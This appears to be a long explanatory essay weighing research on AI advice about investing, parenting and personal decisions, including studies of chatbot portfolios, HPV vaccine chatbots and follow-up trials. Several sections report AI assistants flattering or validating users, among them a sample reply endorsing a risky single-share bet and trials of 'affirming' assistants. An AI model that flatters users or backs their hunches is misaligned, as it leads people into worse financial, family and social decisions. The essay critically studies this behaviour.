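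The optimiser didn't take hunches as input, so two clients with the same holdings and preferences would get the same recommendation, even if one loved a particular share and the other was tired of it. But Owen includes his hunch in his question to the assistant, which may treat the doubled price and the excellent scanners as reasons to buy. A fixed rule can also be wrong, especially one based on past prices, but its errors don't depend on what the client hopes to hear.

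The tool also made its advice easy to follow. Clients could refuse the trades, but accepting them took one click. After talking to an assistant, Owen still has to choose an amount and place the order himself, which gives him another chance to follow his original plan instead of the advice.

### Advice for people who ask an open question

*AI Financial Advice* (Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues, 2026) measured what AI assistants recommend to ordinary people. The researchers asked roughly 1,000 US adults to write three messages to an AI adviser: one describing their finances, one asking how much to spend and one asking how to invest. They then simulated 1,000 lives from age 22 to 89. For each year of each life, they picked messages by someone of similar age, income and employment status, replaced the figures with the simulated person's, and sent the messages to GPT-5.2. A second model turned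 the advice into amounts to spend, save and invest. Random pay changes, job losses and market returns then determined the person's finances for the following year.

One simulated 22-year-old, for example, earned $29,480 and wanted a fairly safe way to start investing. GPT-5.2 suggested building an emergency fund and buying a broad index fund, which holds shares in hundreds or thousands of companies. The second model turned this advice into $6,633 of savings that year, including $5,633 in diversified shares.

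The researchers compared the advice with a life-cycle model, which calculates how much a person should spend, save and invest at each age to get the most out of a lifetime's income. The model allows for unemployment, poor returns and early death, but some of its assumptions are debatable. For instance, it assumes that people don't want to leave money to anyone. Standard versions also recommend that young people put nearly everything in shares. The model is a reasonable standard for prudent planning, but advice that departs from it isn't necessarily bad.

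The broad advice was sound by this standard. A third of the real respondents owned no shares, whereas over 99% of the simulated people who followed the advice eventually owned some. On average they held about 65% of their savings in shares, and this proportion fell after age 45. Almost all their risky investments were in diversified funds. At every age, more than 20% of the real respondents had less than $10,000 in savings, but virtually all the simulated people who followed the advice had a substantial reserve by age 30. GPT-5.2 also raised things people had neglected. Only 6% of respondents mentioned the need for ready cash, but GPT-5.2 did so in 83% of its replies, usually by recommending an emergency fund.

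The details of GPT-5.2's advice were weaker because it relied on rules of thumb. About 30% of the saving rates it recommended were multiples of 10%. It nearly always told retired people to withdraw no more than 4% of their savings a year, a popular rule that the life-cycle model's withdrawals almost never followed. (The paper's text says over 85% of withdrawals were within this limit, but its chart shows 98%.) Its advice cut the spending of people who lost their jobs by about half, even when they had enough savings to avoid most of the cut.

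GPT-5.2 also let portfolios drift. If an investor keeps 10% of his savings in one company's shares and their price doubles while everything else stays the same, they become 18% of his savings. To keep his risk constant, he would sell some of them. The simulated investors made almost no such adjustments, probably because the advice was mostly about where to put new savings. Choukhmane and colleagues cite an earlier study in which real investors offset about half of this drift.

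### How ordinary wording changed the advice

Vereckey's *AI financial advice is surprisingly good* quotes a typical message: "Where should I invest starting with $50 and consistently adding $25 a month after?" This leaves out the person's age, debts and other savings. When the researchers replaced such messages with a detailed one that supplied the missing figures and asked for professional life-cycle advice, GPT-5.2 relied less on round numbers and the 4% rule and cut spending less sharply after a job loss, but it let portfolios drift just as much.

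The advice also varied with how different people worded their messages. Simulated people who used messages written by women held about 3.5 percentage points less of their savings in risky investments than those who used messages written by men, and had 4% less wealth at age 60. Messages written by people with low financial literacy led to a similar shortfall. Messages written by people who had never asked AI for financial advice led to lower savings and almost 6% less wealth at 60.

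Choukhmane and colleagues tested whether GPT-5.2 was reacting to the wording or to the user's sex by randomly adding "I am a man" or "I am a woman" to messages that didn't reveal the user's sex. Messages written by women led to 0.92 points less in risky investments than those written by men, whichever label they carried. The label "woman" lowered the figure by a further 0.54 points, regardless of who wrote the message. Wording therefore accounted for about two-thirds of the difference.

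*What AI Tells People Seeking Low-Cost Financial Advice* (Blumberg, 2026) reports that women more often used words such as "family" and "loan", while men more often used words such as "portfolio" and "crypto". People who wrote about household bills got more cautious advice than people who wrote about investment strategy. Some of this difference may be sensible, since word choice can reveal how much risk a person wants to take. But it also means that advice tends to follow a user's existing attitude, even when the user hasn't argued for anything.

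These differences are small, and they are weak evidence about Owen's case. Only 1.5% of respondents mentioned individual shares and 3.9% mentioned cryptocurrency, so GPT-5.2 rarely had the chance to agree with a hunch. It also answered each message once, without a conversation. The simulation assumes that people follow the advice exactly, but someone who has already picked a share may not.

### Portfolios with the model's own biases

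An earlier set of experiments reached a much less favourable conclusion. Winder, Hildebrand and Hartmann, in *Biased echoes*, asked ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini how to invest $10,000. They varied the investor's age and appetite for risk and collected 270 portfolios, which they compared with a fund that tracks the world's stock markets:

| Measure | Models' portfolios | World fund |
|---|---|---|
| US companies, as a share of all shares held | over 93% | 59% |
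| The three most heavily traded shares of the past three months | up to 28% | 9% |
| Actively managed funds or individual shares | over 51% | 0% |

The portfolios also had higher fees and put more into technology companies. The researchers later tested GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and found similar problems. Asking the model to avoid common investment mistakes helped, but US companies still made up about 80% of the shares.

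Winder and colleagues conclude that the models reinforce investors' biases, but their results are better evidence that models have biases of their own. The investors in the study's messages expressed no preference for US companies or popular shares, so the models had no such bias to reinforce. The models' biases could still reinforce Owen's leaning by coincidence, if the company he likes is American and heavily traded.

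Some of the measures are also questionable. Winder and colleagues count money in the most heavily traded shares as trend chasing, although people trade a share heavily when it falls as well as when it rises. They also count Copilot's placing of over 46% of cautious investors' money in government bonds and similar holdings as a dangerous concentration in one sector, but bonds are a normal choice for someone who dislikes risk. Over the following 18 months, only Copilot's portfolios did significantly worse than the world fund after adjusting for volatility. ChatGPT's and Gemini's did about as well as the fund, though the researchers attribute this to a boom in technology shares.

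These results may differ from the sound advice that Choukhmane and colleagues found partly because the original experiments used GPT-3.5, which is several generations older than GPT-5.2. The messages also asked for a table of investments with their ticker symbols (the codes that identify shares and funds on an exchange), which probably encouraged the models to name individual shares. In *Using Large Language Models for Financial Advice*, Fieberg, Hornuf and colleagues tested 32 models on 64 kinds of investor and found that the models could generally give suitable advice.

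The two sets of results are partly compatible, though. Choukhmane and colleagues counted any broad share fund as diversified, including those holding only US companies. GPT-5.2 mentioned international shares in 12% of its replies, so the concentration in the US may well have persisted without affecting their results.

### Forecasting Nvidia's share price

*AI made executives worse at stock picking* (Çelebi, 2025) covers an experiment described in *Harvard Business Review*. About 300 managers and executives looked at a recent chart of Nvidia's share price, which had risen steeply, and privately forecast what it would be in a month. The researchers then randomly assigned them either to discuss the share in small groups or to consult ChatGPT on their own, after which everyone made a second forecast.

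People who consulted ChatGPT raised their forecasts by $5.11 on average, while those who talked to colleagues lowered theirs by $2.20. The ChatGPT users also gave forecasts with decimals more often than before, and the discussion groups did so less often. The researchers took the use of decimals as a sign of overconfidence. At the end of the month, the ChatGPT users' second forecasts proved less accurate than their first, and the discussion groups' second forecasts proved more accurate.

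The result on accuracy is much weaker than it looks, because all 300 people were forecasting the same price. If both groups' first forecasts had averaged $140, an invented figure, their second forecasts would have averaged $145.11 after ChatGPT and $137.80 after a discussion. The discussion groups' average would then be closer if the price ended the month below about $141.50, and the ChatGPT users' average would be closer if it ended higher. Adding more executives would not help, because they would all still be forecasting one price. To compare accuracy properly, the researchers would need forecasts for many shares over many months, including some that were falling.

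The changes in optimism and precision are better evidence because they don't depend on what the price did next. ChatGPT may have encouraged people to assume that a rising share would keep rising. A falling share would test this explanation, because consulting ChatGPT about it should make people more pessimistic. The decimals are harder to interpret, as some people may have copied a figure from ChatGPT's answer. The version they used had no access to current market data.

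The experiment can't show whether ChatGPT sided with its users, because the average forecast doesn't show whether optimists and pessimists moved in different directions. It does suggest that a few sceptical colleagues can restrain enthusiasm, which ChatGPT did not do in this case.

### Sixty per cent in one share

None of these experiments tested how an assistant responds to someone like Owen, who has already picked a share and an amount. But his risk can still be calculated. He would put $30,000 into the scanner company and leave $20,000 in a savings account. The alternative is to put the $30,000 into a diversified share fund.

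Choukhmane and colleagues' simulation provides suitable assumptions. The savings account pays 2% a year. The fund returns 8.4% on average, with a volatility of 20%. A single share returns 14.7% on average, but with a standard deviation of 82%. Both kinds of return follow a lognormal distribution, in which an investor can lose at most everything but can gain several times the original amount. After one year, Owen's $50,000 would have become:

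| Outcome | $30,000 in one share | $30,000 in a diversified fund |
|---|---|---|
| Bad year (one in ten is worse) | $32,700 | $45,100 |
| Middle outcome | $48,400 | $52,300 |
| Good year (one in ten is better) | $84,200 | $61,600 |
| Average | $54,800 | $52,900 |

The single share has the higher average only because a few enormous gains pull it up. Its median outcome is a 6.6% loss. With the share, Owen would have about a 22% chance of losing more than a quarter of his total savings, compared with about 0.1% with the fund. If he wants a higher average, he could put all $50,000 into the fund, which would give him $54,200 on average and $41,100 in a bad year.

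These figures are for an average share, and a large, established company's shares would be steadier. If they had half the volatility and the same average return as the fund, a bad year would leave Owen with $40,900, still $4,200 less than with the fund. Even if Owen knows the company makes excellent scanners, other investors can find that out too, and the doubled price may already reflect it.

An assistant that supported his plan could reply, "You see this company's product at work every day, which most investors don't. Hospitals rarely switch suppliers, and demand for scans is growing. If you're convinced, a large position lets you benefit fully." The facts in this reply could all be true, and they might justify owning some of the shares. But the assistant uses them to support a large position without explaining why he should invest $30,000 rather than $3,000.

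A more useful reply would be: "What is the $50,000 for, and how much of it could you lose without changing your plans?" Suppose Owen answers that he is saving for a deposit on a flat and could manage with $5,000 less. The assistant can then work out how much to invest:

largest position = loss he can bear ÷ share of the investment lost in a bad case

The single share loses 59% of its value in the table's bad year, so he could invest about $8,500 ($5,000 ÷ 0.59) and keep his loss to about $5,000. To stay within that limit even if the company collapsed, he should invest no more than $5,000, or 10% of his savings. The $30,000 of shares in his original plan would lose $17,700 in the bad year.

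The assistant can give this advice without predicting the share price or persuading Owen that he is wrong about the scanners. But it has to avoid splitting the difference, as the default assistant sometimes did in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment. Even at a compromise of 30% rather than 60%, the shares would lose about $8,800 in the bad year, well over what Owen says he can bear.

Owen could still rationalise by deciding that he can bear to lose $18,000 after all, so the assistant should ask what the money is for before it calculates how much he can invest. He could also write down a rule now to sell part of the holding whenever it exceeds 15% of his savings. If the price doubles again, he will have that rule to follow when he feels surest about the company.

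## Parenting

Unlike Owen, who will find out how his shares performed, parents often wait years to learn whether a decision about a child was right. Many never learn, because nobody can see how the same child would have turned out with a stricter bedtime or at a different school.

An assistant also usually knows the child only through the parent. Joel could open an app and give his own account of the quarrel with Nina, but a toddler can't. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) includes an example conversation with a father going through a divorce. His eight-year-old daughter has thrown her worksheet, screamed "I hate you" and gone to her room crying, and he asks whether to comfort her, make her do the homework or punish her. The assistant can't ask her whether she is upset about the homework, the divorce or something that happened at school.

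Guilt and fear give parents strong motives to seek reassurance. A mother who has just shouted at her son would like to hear that everyone shouts. A diagnosis can also be reassuring if it means she didn't cause his behaviour. Parents looked for reassurance long before they had AI assistants. *Maxillary Frenulum and “Lip Tie”* cites a review which found that parents use social media partly to seek validation for medical decisions. One parent in *A Multimethod Evaluation to Assess Feasibility, Acceptability, and Preliminary Efficacy of HPVVaxFacts*, a trial of a vaccine app, said it is easy to find support online for your own biased ideas.

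### Errors parents bring to the conversation

Parents sometimes think a child's behaviour is deliberate when it isn't. A father whose two-year-old screams in a shop may think the boy is doing it to get his way, and punish him when he is only tired. Erol and Erol (2026), in *Is it a Reliable Guide or a Source to be Approached*, collected written answers from 30 parents in Türkiye who had used AI tools for questions about children aged three or under. One had asked for help with a crying fit in a supermarket. The AI described it as an emotional outburst and advised making the child feel safe and waiting with him, which the parent found more useful than thinking "Why won't he stop?" That looks like a successful correction, although a parent who asks how to approach a crying child may already be inclined towards the kinder explanation.

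Parents can also settle on a diagnosis too early. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 10 in every 100 children of a certain age have ADHD, and that 80% of them keep forgetting their homework, as do 40% of the other children. Then 8 children with ADHD and 36 without it forget their homework, so a forgetful child has about an 18% chance of having ADHD (8 ÷ 44). If the child's father asks an assistant for other signs of ADHD, he will get a list of things that many children do, and he will probably remember an example of each. He would learn more by asking what else makes children forgetful, such as poor sleep or trouble with a friend.

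Parents may also worry more about harm caused by something they do than about equal or greater harm caused by doing nothing, which psychologists call omission bias. A mother who agrees to a vaccination will blame herself if a fever follows. If she refuses it and her daughter develops a preventable cancer thirty years later, perhaps nobody will connect the two. Waiting is sometimes best, as with many rashes and bad weeks of sleep, but an assistant that always treats it as the cautious choice would reinforce this bias.

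### Talking to parents about the HPV vaccine

Human papillomavirus (HPV) causes cervical cancer and several other cancers. The vaccine prevents about 90% of HPV-related cancers, but only around 60% of American adolescents have had it. *Brief Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Conversations and Parental Intentions for HPV Vaccination* (Sehgal, Rai and colleagues, 2025) directly tested whether a chatbot built to correct vaccine hesitancy could persuade hesitant parents.

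In March and April 2025 the researchers recruited 1,297 parents in the US, the UK and Canada, each with a child aged 11 to 17 who was eligible for the vaccine and, as far as the parent knew, hadn't had it. On a scale from 0 to 100, parents rated their likelihood of having the child vaccinated within a year at 27 on average. They also rated possible reasons for not having done so. Side effects rated highest, at 70 out of 100, while not believing in vaccinations averaged 32. Omission bias would produce this pattern, but so would an honest overestimate of how common serious side effects are.

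About a week later, the researchers randomly divided the parents into four groups. One received nothing, and another spent at least three minutes reading about 600 words of official health information from their own country. The other two spent at least three minutes chatting with GPT-4o, which had instructions to encourage vaccination and knew each parent's main reason against it. In one of these groups the model wrote in its usual style, with long paragraphs and bullet points, and in the other it wrote no more than three sentences at a time. Sehgal and colleagues call the first version the "default" chatbot, but this describes only its style, since an ordinary assistant has no instruction to promote a vaccine.

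These are the differences in intention, in points, from parents who received nothing:

| | Immediately | After 15 days | After 45 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official information | +13.5 | +6.1 | +5.9 |
| Chatbot, usual style | +12.1 | +3.3 (not significant) | +3.7 (not significant) |
| Chatbot, short replies | +8.4 | +3.8 | +3.0 (not significant) |

Sehgal and colleagues conclude that the effect of the official information lasted to 45 days, while the chatbots' effects did not. But at 45 days the official information was only 2 or 3 points ahead of the chatbots, which could easily be chance, and the usual-style chatbot's effect narrowly missed significance (p = 0.053). The trial also had about 324 parents per group instead of the planned 431. It gives good evidence that a short chat was no better than the official information, but much weaker evidence that it was worse at 45 days.

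The results may also slightly overstate how well the chatbots did, because 72 parents in the two chatbot groups started the session but left before rating their intention, compared with 20 in the other two groups. The researchers estimated the missing answers statistically, which works only if the parents who left would have answered much like similar parents who stayed.

No group reported significantly more vaccinations than the parents who received nothing. But only 82 parents said their child had received the vaccine by day 45, so the trial could have missed a substantial effect. The plausible effect of the usual-style chatbot ranged from slightly lower odds of vaccination to more than triple the odds. Parents also need to find an available appointment, which a chat doesn't provide.

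A trial in Chinese schools had a much better result. The London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine reports that girls were three times as likely to have had or booked the vaccination if their parents had interacted with a chatbot, which the parents could use at any time for two weeks. The comparison group of parents received nothing, so the trial can't show whether a leaflet would have worked as well.

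A leaflet can rival a conversation with an AI assistant on vaccines because the main facts are the same for every family. A conversation may be more useful when the answer depends on the particular child, since the assistant can ask about details such as what happened just before a tantrum.

### Trust in AI advice about children

In a University of Kansas study begun soon after ChatGPT appeared, 116 parents rated texts about topics such as medication, sleep and diet (Leslie-Miller, Simon and colleagues, 2024, *The critical need for expert oversight of ChatGPT*). An expert wrote some of the texts, and ChatGPT wrote the others under an expert's supervision. Parents rated the two kinds much alike, and where the ratings differed, they favoured ChatGPT. The university's announcement, *ChatGPT needs expert supervision to help parents with children's health care information* (Lynch, 2024), goes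 further than these results support by reporting that parents trust AI more than health professionals when they don't know who the author is.

The researchers hid who wrote each text, so parents were judging how the texts read, not whether to trust a machine. The parents also never saw ChatGPT's unsupervised work, and Lynch mentions that some early drafts contained mistakes. The study is now mainly of historical interest, as evidence that even an early model could sound as credible as a specialist.

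Parents can be warier when they know an answer comes from AI. In *Exploring the Acceptance and Opportunities of Using a Specific Generative AI Chatbot*, parents of children with rheumatic diseases worried that ChatGPT drew on unreliable sources and could easily get complicated medical questions wrong.

The Turkish parents had all used AI tools to ask about fevers, sleep refusal and whether a child's behaviour was normal for his age. Erol and Erol report that filtering the answers through what parents knew of their own child was more common than applying them directly. However, their summary lists four parents who applied advice directly, three who filtered it and three who relied on professionals for the final decision. The study shows that all three habits exist, but its numbers are too small to show which is most common. It also relies on parents' own accounts, and people who accept an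 answer without checking it may not notice that they have done so.

### Whether assistants back a parent's first instinct

Nobody seems to have run an experiment on whether an ordinary assistant validates a parent's first instinct about sleep, discipline, screen time or a diagnosis. The closest evidence is Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), which examined about 38,000 conversations in which users asked what they should do in their own lives. A Claude model judged whether Claude had been willing to push back, hold its position and keep its praise in proportion, and found sycophancy in 9% of the conversations. Parenting was one of nine subjects, and the only exceptions Anthropic names to the generally low rate are spirituality (38%) and relationships (25%).

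So Claude probably flatters parents less than it flatters people in love. But Anthropic was evaluating its own product, and the grader had the same one-sided account as the assistant. If a mother leaves out that her son hit the other boy first, a reply that takes her side may look proportionate.

ThePrint's *Asking Claude for health or legal tips?* (2026) reports that parents also pushed back less often than users asking about relationships (7.9% of conversations compared with 21%) and had shorter conversations (under 7 turns on average compared with 22). Anthropic found sycophancy twice as often when users pushed back (18%) as when they didn't (9%), which may partly explain why parenting did not stand out for sycophancy. Parents may have pushed back less because they accept answers too readily, or because they ask practical questions, such as how to prepare a bottle, that leave little to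 argue about. It would be worth finding out which, since ThePrint reports that 82% of the parenting conversations were high-stakes.

### A parent who thinks a teacher is unfair

Marta's nine-year-old son, Ben, has lost his break three times in two weeks for talking in class. He tells her that everyone talks but Mrs Hale notices only him. Marta writes to an assistant: "Ben's teacher is picking on him. How do I get her to stop?"

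She may be right, but Ben may also talk more than the others, or he may have trouble hearing and keep asking his neighbour what to do. Marta did not see what happened, so the assistant has only her account of what Ben told her.

A validating reply would tell her that no child should feel singled out and that she is right to stand up for Ben, then offer to draft a complaint. She would learn nothing new about Mrs Hale, but the accusation would become easier to send and harder to take back. If Ben has a hearing problem, the reply would also delay its discovery.

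Prothero (2025), in *Did This Parent Hire a Lawyer?*, reports that American schools spend hours answering legalistic complaints that parents have written with chatbots, about matters that would normally take minutes. Schools Week cites survey data in which 61% of headteachers in England had noticed parents using AI in complaints. Some of these complaints cite several laws and demand severe punishment for teachers, and schools have received formal complaints about matters as small as a cold lunch. Other heads said that AI helped parents who would otherwise have struggled to complain. These reports show that parents use assistants to write complaints, but they do not show that assistants created the grievances.

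An assistant that contradicts Marta might tell her that teachers rarely pick on children and that Ben is probably leaving something out. It has no more evidence for this than for the opposite view. Marta may dismiss the reply, since people tend to discount advice that is far from their own opinion. If she accepts it and Mrs Hale is unfair, Ben will learn that there is no point in telling his mother.

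In an information-seeking reply, the assistant would ask what happened just before each punishment, whether other children lost their break and what Mrs Hale has said about it. Marta needs questions like these, whose answers could count against her view. "Has she been unfair to him at other times?" is also a request for information, but it would lead Marta to collect only examples that fit, like a person who tests "successive even numbers" with more even numbers. The assistant could suggest that she ask Ben to describe the lesson from the beginning and send Mrs Hale a short note: "Ben has missed three breaks. Could you tell me what happened, and what would help?"

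If Mrs Hale replies that he turns round whenever she gives instructions, Marta might book a hearing test. If Mrs Hale can't describe any of the incidents, or admits that other children did the same without losing their break, Marta has a much stronger complaint than before, and the assistant can help her write it.

Marta has time for questions because nothing has to happen before the next school day. The father whose daughter was crying in her room needed an answer that night. An assistant could reasonably tell him to comfort her and leave the worksheet until morning, since he would lose little if that advice was wrong. If Ben had said that Mrs Hale hit him, Marta should contact the head straight away instead of trying to hear both sides first.

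### When reassurance is the right answer

Many parents who ask whether they are failing their children are doing well, and some ask because they are conscientious. Telling these parents that they are doing well is accurate. Several of the Turkish parents said that AI made them less anxious, and one felt calmer and more in control after learning that a difficulty was a normal part of development. Needless doubt can also do harm, for instance if it leads parents to abandon a bedtime routine that was beginning to work or to put a healthy child through tests.

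But reassurance, like agreement, is informative only if a parent with a real problem would have received a different answer. An assistant should therefore explain why it is reassuring the parent and when that reassurance would no longer apply. Suppose a mother asks whether it is normal that her 14-month-old isn't walking. "You're a wonderful mother, trust your instincts" could be said to any parent about any child. A more helpful answer would tell her that many healthy children start walking later than this, and that she should see a doctor if he isn't walking by 18 months or stops doing things he could do before.

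The same applies to a parent's own conduct. One of the Turkish parents lost her temper, raised her voice and then asked an AI tool how to put things right. An assistant can tell such a parent that one outburst is unlikely to do lasting damage and help her word an apology. If she adds that it happens every night, or that she is afraid she will hurt her child, she needs another adult's help at once, and comforting her could delay that help.

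## What people do in the weeks after the conversation

Marta might read the assistant's questions about Ben, close the app and send her complaint anyway. Or she might write to Mrs Hale as it suggested, but find the exchange cold and take her next worry to a sister who always sides with her. Neither outcome would appear in a transcript of the conversation. Over a year, Marta's decisions will depend more on whom she keeps asking than on any one answer.

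### Following the advice

For *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) asked people what they had done in the two to three weeks after a conversation with GPT-4o. The researchers, most of them at the UK government's AI Security Institute, recruited a representative sample of 2,302 UK adults. Most participants spent 20 minutes discussing a health, career or relationship problem of their choice with GPT-4o. A control group talked with it about a hobby or interest.

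At the follow-up, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the assistant's advice. In the control group, which had discussed hobbies and also received suggestions, 59.5% said the same. The researchers had told everyone to treat the advice with caution. People with the most severe problems followed it least often, but 62% of them still did. Whether people followed the advice didn't depend on how much was at stake.

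These rates may look high beside the older experiments, in which people moved about a third of the way towards an adviser's estimate, because a 20-minute chat can contain many suggestions and someone who acted on only one could truthfully say yes. If a conversation contained ten suggestions and a person had an independent 13% chance of acting on each, about 75% of people would act on at least one (1 − 0.87¹⁰), even though they would ignore most of the suggestions.

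People also follow advice to do what they were going to do anyway. If a man has already decided to ask for a pay rise and GPT-4o tells him to do so, he will report three weeks later that he followed its advice. The study didn't record which way people were leaning beforehand, so we can't tell from the 75.6% how many changed course. We can't tell from the 16-point lead over the hobby group either, because trying a new running route is a different kind of suggestion from confronting a manager. Luettgau and colleagues acknowledge that memory and politeness could inflate both rates.

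A better test would randomise the advice itself. Suppose an assistant told a random half of a set of unhappy employees to raise the problem with their manager, and the other half to look for another job. If 50% of the first group spoke to their manager, and 35% of the second group did so unprompted, the advice would have changed what 15 people in 100 did, although all 50 in 100 who spoke to their manager in the first group would say they had followed it.

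People were more likely to follow advice that had surprised them, which suggests they weren't only reporting what they had already planned. Objections likewise seem to sway people more when they haven't already thought of them. An overall score for the assistant's sycophancy didn't predict whether people followed its advice, but flattery did in a later exploratory analysis. These are correlations, and people who like flattery may both draw it out of an assistant and be readier to do what it suggests.

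Following the advice brought no lasting gain in well-being over a chat about hobbies. Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse than those who had discussed a hobby, perhaps because hobbies are a more cheerful topic, but this difference had gone by the follow-up. People who followed the advice felt better than those who didn't, but so did people who followed advice about their hobbies. Motivated people may simply be more likely both to act on suggestions and to feel better.

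This doesn't show that the advice was useless, because the study had no group without a chat, and well-being after three weeks is a poor measure of whether a decision was right. A woman who rightly leaves a secure job may be miserable for months. The study also provides little evidence about dangerous advice, because a filter checked every reply and replaced any that it classed as harmful. Without the filter, about 1% of participants would have seen at least one potentially harmful reply.

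### Three weeks with an affirming assistant

Ibrahim and colleagues surveyed 228 people about what they want from different advisers. Respondents wanted more understanding and validation from someone close to them than from an AI, but about as much practical information from either. A second study, with 391 people, compared an affirming assistant with a neutral one after a real conversation. The affirming assistant scored higher on giving people certainty, and on the understanding and validation that survey respondents had wanted more from people close to them. It scored no higher on practical information.

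The main trial lasted three weeks. About 1,400 US adults started it, and the analysis covers 1,364 of them. The researchers randomly assigned participants to an affirming, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no AI. Those with an assistant had 12 conversations with it about personal matters. The researchers chose topics in which the user was considering something unwise, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, so that uncritical support could do harm. The assistant had no memory of earlier conversations.

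These are the differences between the affirming and neutral groups:

| Outcome | Affirming compared with neutral |
|---|---|
| Preference for asking the assistant over close friends and family | +0.19 SD |
| Satisfaction with social interactions | −0.20 SD |
| Time spent with other people | −0.03 SD (not significant) |
| Feeling understood by other people | −0.08 SD (not significant) |
| Intellectual humility (accepting that one may be wrong) | +0.01 SD (not significant) |
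| Rating oneself above the average person | +0.06 SD (not significant) |

Both significant effects are small. Average social satisfaction was 5.51 out of 7 in the affirming group and 5.70 in the neutral group. If you picked one person at random from each group, the person from the affirming group would be less satisfied about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. Social satisfaction was also an exploratory measure. Of the four primary outcomes the researchers named in advance, only the preference for the assistant over close others showed an effect.

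That preference also appeared early and then held steady, so the trial gives no sign that it builds up, though three weeks is a short time to look for this. Only people's sense that the assistant understood them grew over the sessions. Ibrahim and colleagues think this explains the fall in satisfaction, because friends seem less understanding when compared with an assistant that always seems to understand. People in the neutral group felt better understood by other people than by the assistant, by 0.56 points, while in the affirming group the gap was 0.13. The explanation is plausible, but the researchers randomised which assistant people used, not how understood they felt, so the link between feeling understood and satisfaction is only a correlation.

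In this trial, three weeks of affirmation did not make people more arrogant or drive them away from their friends, and it made them no more certain of their views than the neutral assistant did. This agrees with the null result in the same team's study of blame after a quarrel, but conflicts with the finding that single political conversations raised people's opinion of themselves relative to the average person. That effect may have been temporary.

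Two less prominent results matter more for decisions. People said they were more likely to act on the affirming assistant's advice, and the researchers found that advice more self-focused and less considerate of others. In the British study, people who said they intended to follow advice were more likely to report later that they had. An affirming assistant could therefore lead people to treat others worse without making them more certain of themselves. The trial's main measures, which concern people's attitudes and social lives, would not have detected this.

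Preferring the assistant would also affect people's decisions if they consulted it instead of a friend who would have objected. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a woman is wrong in 30 of every 100 decisions, and that her friends would object to 60% of her mistakes and an affirming assistant to 20%. If she takes 5 of the 100 decisions to the assistant instead of a friend, 1.5 of them will be mistakes, and about 0.6 more mistakes will go unchallenged. A shift of that size would hardly matter for most people, but if she took all 100 decisions to the assistant, 12 more mistakes would go unchallenged.

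### Which assistant people go back to

Experiments seem to disagree about whether people prefer to keep using an assistant that affirms or flatters them. When people tried all three versions of Ibrahim and colleagues' assistant, 54.6% most wanted to continue with the affirming one. They tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. They were no more likely than people who chose another version to say that their choice gave the most useful advice, and those who chose the challenging version more often said that theirs was the most objective. In the experiment with 30 assigned decisions, extra flattery made people slightly less keen to use the assistant again.

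*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* helps to reconcile the two. Its 200 participants debated policies such as a four-day working week with a version of GPT-5.4-mini. On average, people rated the ordinary version 4.41 out of 5 for satisfaction and 4.26 for trust. They gave 3.76 and 3.73 to an "objective" version, which was told to judge claims on their merits and stay respectful. They rated flattering versions no higher than the ordinary one.

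In *When AI Gives Advice*, Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked teachers, counsellors, fitness coaches and others with experience of giving advice to compare replies to posts on a Reddit forum about self-discipline. Without knowing the source, these raters ranked GPT-4o and GPT-5 above the forum's own top-voted comments, especially when they considered long-term benefit. They rated GPT-4o better than GPT-5 on every measure except sycophancy. The replies weren't addressed to the raters, so vanity can't explain why they preferred the more flattering model. In a separate survey of 148 students, many said they would rather discuss a personal problem with a friend-like or ordinary chatbot than with one that behaved like a coach.

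| Source | Task | Versions | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Own personal situation | Affirming, neutral, challenging | A majority chose affirming |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | Assigned decisions | Ordinary, more flattering | Slightly favoured ordinary |
| *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* | Policy debates | Objective, ordinary, two flattering | Objective rated lowest, the rest similar |
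| Kumar and colleagues (students) | Hypothetical personal problem | Friend-like, coach-like, ordinary | Many preferred friend-like or ordinary |

The studies disagree mostly because they compared their flattering assistants with different alternatives. Ibrahim and colleagues used a neutral assistant and a challenging one, while Conlon and Schwardmann used an ordinary assistant that already flattered people. A user could easily prefer some warmth to none without wanting more than the ordinary assistant gives. This also fits the quarrel experiments, where people rated affirming advisers higher than advisers that told them they were wrong.

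The subject probably matters as well. Someone describing a rift with a brother may mainly want to be understood, whereas someone working out the tax on $50,000 wants the answer. Before each of the 30 decisions, Conlon and Schwardmann asked participants whether they would like to discuss it with an AI. People were keener when a task was complex or had a right answer, and less keen when it was a moral one. They showed no tendency to seek help where the assistant was most likely to entrench their view. But the researchers set these tasks, and people may behave differently when they decide for themselves whether to consult an AI about a family rift.

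The measures also differ, because "Which would you most want to continue talking to?" favours pleasant assistants and "How useful was it?" favours competent ones. Neither question tests whether people would still choose the flattering assistant after discovering that it had misled them. In the older research on advisers, people who got feedback overwhelmingly chose accuracy over agreement.

It is also unclear what people disliked about the objective assistant. Its instructions changed both how often it agreed and how it sounded, so people may have objected to its manner rather than to being contradicted. People came away less confident of their opinion in 13.9% of its debates, compared with 3.6% for the ordinary version, which is an effect a good adviser might want. If users mark an assistant down for making them less sure, a developer who relies on their ratings will remove some of its usefulness,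 but if they object only to its brusqueness, the developer can fix the tone and keep the disagreement.

### Assistants that know the user

Many assistants now remember earlier conversations, which might make their advice more relevant or just harder to resist. In the British study, giving GPT-4o each person's background and answers about their problem raised the share who reported following its advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. An assistant that remembered months of conversations would have far more information about the user than GPT-4o had in that study.

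*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, tested an assistant's memory over a longer period. In the study, 992 people discussed relationships with an assistant every day for five days. One version had a memory of the previous days' conversations, another had a profile based on a long questionnaire, and the third had no information about the user. Most outcomes were the same in all three groups. Personalisation didn't make people feel closer to the assistant, regret more of what they had told it or accept more of its impossible suggestions in a test of over-reliance.

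After the first conversation, people in both personalised groups were less inclined to take the advice. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that an assistant may feel intrusive if it seems to know users too soon, but that can't explain the result in the memory group, whose assistant had nothing to remember on the first day. As the researchers note, both personalised versions also had different instructions from the third, which may be the real cause.

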